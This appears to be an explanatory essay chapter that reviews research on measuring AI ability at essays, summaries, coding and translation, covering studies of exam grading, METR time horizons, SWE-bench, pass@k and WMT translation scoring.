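Human graders may mark an essay down because they think AI wrote it. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays that they thought were "very likely" AI-generated. Those essays may also have been worse, but a fair comparison still has to hide from graders whether a person or an AI wrote each essay.

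### Getting a good grade

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, set up accounts for 33 fictitious students at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They used the accounts to submit 63 GPT-4 scripts, essentially unedited, to real take-home psychology exams in five modules. The markers, who did not know about the study, flagged four of the scripts for some kind of misconduct or poor practice. The other scripts earned grades about half a degree class above those of real students, and only 16% of students beat the median AI grade on their module.

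Only 17 of the scripts were essays, each about 1,500 words long. The other 46 consisted of answers of up to 200 words. GPT-4 clearly beat the students on the second-year essay paper, where it had 14 scripts. It did worse than most of them on the final-year paper, but it had only three scripts there, so that result could easily be chance. Some of the students it was compared with had probably used AI too.

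Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so if the pass mark for this item is a good undergraduate grade, they almost certainly meet it now.

### Beating an expert writer

A good student essay is still much worse than good professional writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative comparison with experts, though it used literary passages, not essays. In the study, 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing produced passages of up to 450 words. Between them, they imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

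Readers then chose the better of two passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without being told which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay readers were 516 people with college degrees. When judging style, readers also saw the original author's passage.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had been asked to emulate. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI text and, in brackets, the share of times it was chosen.

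| AI text and question | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than the percentages do. If readers choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26 and the odds of choosing the human text are 26 to 74. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from their odds ratios.

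Experts strongly preferred human writing until the researchers fine-tuned the model. After that they strongly preferred the AI's imitation of style, and slightly preferred its writing overall. Lay readers already thought the prompted models wrote better. The experts seem to have changed their minds partly because fine-tuning removed habits they disliked, such as clichés. Software for detecting AI text caught 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

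Whether readers prefer AI writing thus depends on which readers are asked. How much they agree with each other also matters. On the quality of the prompted models' passages, agreement beyond chance was 0.41 among experts and only 0.08 among lay readers. The lay readers' average preference is real, but it doesn't show that they share a standard that the AI met.

Fine-tuning also weakens the result as evidence of generality. The passages that beat the experts came from 30 separate versions of GPT-4o, each trained to imitate one author, which is a step back towards one system per task. The passages were short, and the instructions supplied the content, so the study did not test whether a model can decide what to say, as an essayist must.

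### True and new arguments

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, tried to measure how unusual the claims in essays are. They compared 1,375 school essays with 1,000 AI essays on the same two topics. A program turned each essay's central claims into points in a mathematical space, with similar claims close together, and counted a claim as rare if it had few near neighbours. The AI essays scored 0.998 out of 1 for coherence and logic, against 0.609 for the students' essays, but the claims in the AI essays were only about a fifth as rare.

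This is suggestive, but I would not lean on it.

The models were old ones such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and a model scored the essays' quality. A thousand essays from a handful of models will also resemble one another more than essays by many different students, which alone makes each claim look less rare. The two groups did not differ significantly on the combined originality score, which also counts argument structure and quality. A rare claim is also not necessarily new or true. One student essay did well partly because it asked how people would get to work in the rain.

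AI can produce mathematical arguments that are true and new, as the 2026 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture showed. A program could check every step of that disproof, but most essays make claims about the world that somebody has to look up.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated that work for research reports with citations. They gave 14 models web search and 130 questions, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of supported claims, and GPT-5.4's rate was 48%.

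Raising the limit on calls to search tools from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The check counted a claim as failed if the source did not mention it or if the grading model was uncertain. It also applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it, which the report's writer may not have intended. Newer models have also come out since. Even so, for most of these models, readers could not safely assume that a working link to a relevant page supported the sentence.

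### Summaries that read well and summaries that are right

A summary has a source to check it against, which makes it easier to test than an essay. It needs to be faithful, meaning that it says only what the source supports. Take this invented passage:

> Patients on the new drug left hospital a day earlier than patients on the old one. However, more of them returned within a month (14% against 9%), so the hospital kept the old drug as its first choice.

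And this summary:

> Patients on the new drug left hospital a day earlier, and fewer of them returned within a month.

The summary is fluent, but it reverses the finding that decided which drug the hospital used. Sixteen of its 18 words appear in the passage. A correct summary, "Those given the newer medicine went home sooner but came back more often", shares only two of its 13 words with the passage. A score based on shared words would be much higher for the false summary. GPT-2's summary scores have the same weakness because they also counted shared words.

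Newer tests check whether the source implies what the summary says, often by using another model. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) applied this method to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Connecting the models to a database of medical research improved faithfulness by 0.013, which was statistically significant but tiny.

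Error rates depend heavily on the task. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a public leaderboard on which GPT-4, with access to retrieved documents, made things up in about 3% of document-summary tests. In the cited reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, which summarize many web pages at once, 23% to 61% of claims lacked support. The two tests count different things, so the gap is not an exact measure of difficulty. But condensing one document that the model is given seems far safer than combining dozens that it had to find.

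A summary can also mislead without saying anything false. "Patients on the new drug left hospital a day earlier" is faithful to the passage above but leaves out the reason not to use the drug. *DRBench Pro* (2026) distinguishes whether the source supports each claim from whether anything relevant is missing. If a test measured only support, a model could score well by saying very little.

### Mistaking fluency for competence

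People who write well about a subject usually know something about it, because it is hard to write several clear pages on kidney disease without having learned about kidneys. Readers assume the same of machines. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against this assumption, which they call the "Chauncey Gardiner effect" after the film character whom people take seriously only because he looks the part.

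A February 2026 *Nature* commentary by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues defends judging AI by its output. They argue that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't demand this of AI. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about the commentary, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that we know other people produce their answers in roughly the way we do. He compared judging by output to judging fruit by a glance in a grocery store, which works well until shoppers learn that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

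Maudlin's point shows why the same essay can be weaker evidence of competence when a model wrote it, though it does not show that models lack competence. The results on citations give a practical reason to agree. The *Nature* article answers that people also misremember things and state them confidently. That is true, but another commenter noted that a human expert can usually say where their knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are harder to predict.

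A model that earns good grades from blind markers can organise material on almost any subject into the form that readers expect. This ability is much broader than anything MYCIN or Deep Blue could do, since the examiner can choose the topic. Good grades don't establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the argument adds anything new. They are also weak evidence of how well a model handles longer work, because the school essays in these tests were typically about 350 words long, the literary passages 450 and the university essays 1,500.

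## Computer code

Code is the easiest of the familiar items to score, because anyone can check a program by running it. The task setter writes tests, each with an input and the correct output, and a computer can check within seconds whether the program passes them all. This requires no rubric, second marker or blind grading. Code is also one of the easiest items to train, because developers can automatically reward a model whenever its program passes.

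Tests can still miss mistakes, because they only cover the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list by starting from zero and switching to any larger number it meets. It will pass every test that uses only positive numbers, but given −5, −2 and −9, it will answer 0, which isn't on the list.

"Can code" also means much more than it used to. In 2021 it meant writing a function of a few lines. A few years later it meant fixing a bug in a large existing program, and in late 2026 it can mean finishing a job that takes a skilled person more than a day.

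### Short functions, and how many tries the model gets

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark. It has 164 Python problems, each with a written description and a set of tests (*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, 2024).

A model can write a different program each time someone asks, so testers have to decide how many tries to allow. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the standard way to estimate it. The tester has the model write n programs for a problem, counts the number c that are correct, and calculates:

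pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is therefore the share of possible sets of k programs in which every program fails. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

If a model writes 10 programs for one problem and gets 3 right, its pass@1, the score for one try, is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For five tries, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. With eight tries the score reaches 100%, because only seven programs failed. A quicker method is to treat 30% as the true chance of success and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently gives too low an answer.

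So the same ten programs support both "solves this less than a third of the time" and "nearly always solves this". The choice of k can even change which model looks better. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 of 47.0% with one try, 74.9% with 10 and 92.1% with 100. A version of Meta's Code Llama scores 43.3%, 77.4% and 94.1%. OpenAI's model is ahead with one try and behind with 10 or 100, though the gaps are small and testers don't all draw the same number of samples.

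A large k is reasonable when the user already has good tests, because a computer can then throw away the failures. Most people who ask for a program don't have any. They either take the first answer or read several and pick one, and for them pass@1 is much closer to the truth. (Someone who needs the program to work every time needs a stricter measure still.)

HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest. Current models solve nearly all of its problems, and because these have been public since 2021, the models' training data may well have included the answers.

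### Repairing real software

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, replaced short exercises with 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a user's report of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code to resolve it. Testers then run the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, plus older tests to check that nothing else broke. This is much harder than writing a function, because the model first has to find the right place to make the change in a large body of code. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 80% of a 500-problem subset that engineers had checked for fairness. Successors such as SWE-bench Pro require larger changes.

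A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look at more than test results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary of research by the evaluation non-profit METR, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They rejected them for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions.

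This is good evidence that a passing score overstates how much of the work is ready to use, but weaker evidence about what the models can do. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so the figure should be compared with the human rate. A person whose fix is rejected for its style can also usually revise and resubmit it, which a one-shot benchmark doesn't allow.

### Measuring jobs by how long they take people

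When tasks range from a one-line fix to several days of work, the percentage a model solves depends mostly on the mix of tasks. METR instead measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

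P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

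The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an employee who has known the code for years. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

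GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or a little under fourfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

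The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had faced this problem all year. In January it noted that its tests contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and a test can't separate two models that both pass nearly everything. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra explains that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long they would take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

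Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

Outside analysts have mostly found the trend more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder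 tasks to stronger people, which he could not test.

Task length is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this is no reason to discount their latest gains.

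The most serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples are rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability instead of using direct measurements. But METR itself had found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scoring covers the work as a whole and not only whether it passes automatic checks. Anyone who takes "27 hours" to mean that models can do more than three days of an employee's ordinary work is probably overestimating them by a lot.

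### Code written and software released

Two 2026 studies look at what happens when developers use these models at work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it into the product. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, and the company labelled about 90% of all its pull requests as written by AI.

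AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 times to the full doubling. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects for adoption alone. The gain from adoption was about 44% in code collections started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer code is probably more like the tidy, self-contained tasks in benchmarks.

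The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which seems reassuring after the SWE-bench rejections, but reviewers had also become less strict. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Acceptance by a maintainer is a better standard than passing the tests only if the maintainer reads the code.

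In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
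|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. A standard function with that elasticity, giving the two inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration, is:

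output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort are both 1, output is 1. If AI made code unlimited while effort stayed at 1, output would rise only to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Other weights would change this limit, but output would still be limited.

These results distinguish writing code from producing software, either of which "can code" might mean. Writing code is one stage in producing software, and the later stages have sped up much less. This doesn't show that models can't do the later stages, because people were still doing most of that work. The value of the extra software is also unclear. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build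 for their own use, which the developers in He and colleagues' study might consider a large part of the industry.

### Whether skill at code carries over

Success at code is strong evidence of a model's ability at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Whether it is evidence of ability at other tasks depends partly on whether learning to code makes a model better at them.

Learning to predict code could plausibly help a model reason in general, because programs set out procedures in explicit steps and keep track of values as they change. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by training models with and without code in the initial training text. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54. The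 largest models had 2.8 billion adjustable parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). A higher proportion of code in the training data helped with mathematics and with tasks that need a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. The two studies disagree about world knowledge, but this may be because they used different training mixtures and tests. Some transfer from code to reasoning seems likely, though it appears to be modest and strongest for tasks that already resemble code.

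Both studies concern the initial training on text. Much of the recent progress in coding has come from rewarding models for answers that pass a check, and skills learned that way may transfer differently. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are harder to verify. However, METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though from very different starting levels. Either transfer between fields or separate training for each one would produce that pattern.

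METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models that matched skilled programmers did not match people at these tasks, but two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff presumably have high standards for work so close to their own speciality. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results may soon be out of date.

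## Translation

Many AI researchers used to think that translating really well, unlike the other items on the list, would require a machine to understand everything, because people write about everything. By contrast, a machine might play chess or diagnose infections while knowing about nothing else. If the researchers were right, translation alone would be enough to test for general capability.

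Researchers call a task of this kind "AI-complete", meaning that only a system with general intelligence could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Mathematicians can prove that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a huge class. Nobody has proved anything similar about translation, and no known procedure turns a system that translates well into one that drives well. The claim that translation is AI-complete is therefore a conjecture about what translating well requires.

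### The box in the pen

The best-known argument for the conjecture predates the term. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told a story about Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" means either a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out which meaning was intended.

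Bar-Hillel was replying to a popular idea from a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver, which helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel thought this was true only for intelligent readers. The story doesn't give any sizes, but the reader already knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen.

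His colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel called that "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough. A person who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on forever. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

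Bar-Hillel admitted he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, a person has to check the machine's output before anyone can treat it as equal to a qualified translator's. He was happy with that arrangement and thought researchers were wasting time by insisting on full automation. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and predicted that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on technical texts.

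The argument is that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, which machines cannot have. People who call translation AI-complete agree that it can require this knowledge, but think a machine could acquire it and learn to reason with it. By then, in their view, the machine would have general intelligence.

### Useful translation from narrow systems

Machine translation became useful long before computers had much knowledge of everyday objects. SYSTRAN was an early example, and Google Translate later let people read foreign websites and menus, though it could only translate.

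The early systems show that some useful translation doesn't require general intelligence, but Bar-Hillel never believed otherwise. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he expected partly mechanised translation of high quality to become commercially available soon. For full automation, he required unchecked output to match the work of a qualified translator. The early systems came nowhere near that standard, so they don't refute the conjecture about high-quality translation.

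Newer specialised systems are a more serious challenge. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that, for English into Chinese, raters gave 88.2 out of 100 to Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model trained for translation, and 82.1 to the professional human translation. A system can apparently match a professional on such texts without being good at much else. However, most of the 2025 entrants built on general language models, so their systems had probably learned a great deal about the world before they were specialised. High-quality translation may well require broad knowledge, but it doesn't seem to require everything that people mean by general intelligence.

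Bar-Hillel's second claim has held up less well than his first. Current language models handle the pen sentence easily. Learning to predict a large part of the web seems to have served much the same purpose as a universal encyclopedia, though nobody wrote them one.

Systems still mistranslate some similar sentences, though. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although holders of a men's record are men.

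The models almost certainly know that. Each example in this benchmark comes with rules that name the mistakes to look for, and a translation passes only if it satisfies every rule. The language models passed 7.3% of the examples on average. When Zouhar and colleagues showed the models the rules before they translated, the pass rate rose to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%. Some of the rules reveal the answer, so the increase to 89.8% overstates what the models knew. Even so, the main difficulty seems to be noticing that a sentence requires a piece of knowledge. Bar-Hillel had expected the difficulty to be having the knowledge and reasoning from it.

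### How translations are scored

A sentence usually has many good translations, and they may share few words. The oldest widely used automatic score, BLEU, therefore has the same weakness as the word-overlap scores for summaries. IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference, which is a translation that a person has already made:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

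Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. B penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. For these it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation, and for all others it is 1.

The German sentence "Die Sitzung wurde abgesagt, weil der Direktor krank war" has the reference translation "The meeting was cancelled because the director was ill". Two other translations score as follows when capitals and punctuation are ignored.

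| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director was sick, so they called off the meeting. | 5/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| The meeting was cancelled because the director was late. | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.86 |

The first is a good translation and the second gets the reason wrong. BLEU was meant for whole test sets, where a zero on one sentence has little effect on the overall score. It helped researchers tell poor systems from mediocre ones, but it is much less useful for comparing good systems, because most of their differences from the reference are legitimate choices.

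Learned metrics such as COMET are meant to solve this. Developers train a neural network on translations that people have rated, and the network predicts ratings for new ones. Some versions don't need a reference translation. Zouhar and colleagues find that these scores match human ratings better than overlap scores do, but are hard to interpret and easy to game. In one of their examples, an English speaker says that a racehorse was "travelling beautifully", and Google Translate used a Czech verb for going on a journey. A human rater gave this version 70%, the lowest mark of the four translations, but the metric gave it 86%, the highest.

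The most informative method is to have people mark the errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, label its type (such as mistranslation or bad grammar) and call it minor or major. A formula then adds up penalties, commonly 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. "Late" instead of "ill" would add 5 points, while "called off" would add none. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT used for most languages in 2025, is quicker. Raters highlight minor and major errors without labelling their type, and give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

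Raters don't always agree about translation errors. When WMT had the raters for each language score a shared set of passages, their scores had a correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. Averages over hundreds of passages can still be fairly reliable, but a gap of a point or two between systems doesn't mean much.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that they had matched human translators, having already made a similar claim about speech recognition. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared single sentences from WMT's 2017 news test with their translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The best system averaged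 about 69, within a point of professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned. It scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

This was an advance, but the definition is lenient, because a study can fail to find a difference if its raters are careless or its test is too small.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators the same machine and human translations, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles, and asked which they preferred. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese source, and others judged how well the English read.

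| What raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is consistent with what Microsoft reported, since the machine's small lead was not statistically significant. The translators significantly preferred the human version when they judged whole documents. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence. If a system translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence may be fine, but the article will still confuse readers.

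The professionals preferred the human English even in single sentences, so the choice of raters or the question they answered must have mattered as well as the use of documents. Toral and colleagues also pointed out in 2018 that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Such translations tend to be simpler and easier to turn back into English. When the researchers counted only sentences originally written in Chinese, the evidence for parity disappeared.

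The claim of parity was therefore true for isolated sentences from that particular mix of texts, as judged by crowd workers. WMT has since changed its methods to meet these objections. In 2025 it used only texts originally written in the source language and had raters judge passages in the context of their documents.

### The leading systems in 2025

WMT's 2025 comparison covered 60 systems, including general language models, online translation services and systems entered by research groups. For the news, social media and speech texts, the organisers picked passages that a program predicted would be hard to translate. People then rated about 18 of the systems in each of 16 language pairs.

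Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. Its lead over the next system ranged from almost nothing in Ukrainian to nine points in Icelandic. The table shows the highest-scoring system for a selection of languages. Scores can be compared only within a row, because each language had its own raters.

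| From English into | Best system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
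| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024), the figure was seven of 11, though for different languages and texts. A professional made each of these translations, but nobody revised them as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. A system that beats one has done better than a competent professional's ordinary work, which is still a much higher standard than the one in the survey of AI researchers, where the question was about untrained bilinguals.

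Fiction came out as the easiest type of text, although Bar-Hillel wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that a good translator of novels needs imagination, some creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and culture. But the English fiction in the 2025 test was two chapters of an amateur story from the internet, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. They also point out that judging translations by marking their errors may reward one that contains no mistakes but loses the author's voice. Speech was the hardest material, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that already contained errors.

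### Why the organisers distrust automatic scores

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used only automatic metrics, and warned that its ranking may overrate systems that use similar metrics to choose among several candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for every language pair except English into Bhojpuri. Its developers had used two automatic metrics as the reward in training, and the ranking used closely related metrics. Human raters still thought it was good in many languages, but usually not the best.

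The raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic. Several systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian variety the task asked for. The organisers explain that metrics of this kind often don't check which language a translation is in. An educated Egyptian could presumably read the output, so the raters probably scored it low more because they thought it was in the wrong language than because the Arabic was poor.

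Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on their collection of difficult examples. One learned metric that works without a reference translation gave the human translations a lower average score than those of any model.

WMT (2026) decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for its 2026 comparison, and to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones. It also planned to test whether systems follow instructions, such as to use a client's glossary or a formal tone. Professional translators do this all the time, but earlier tests mostly didn't measure it.

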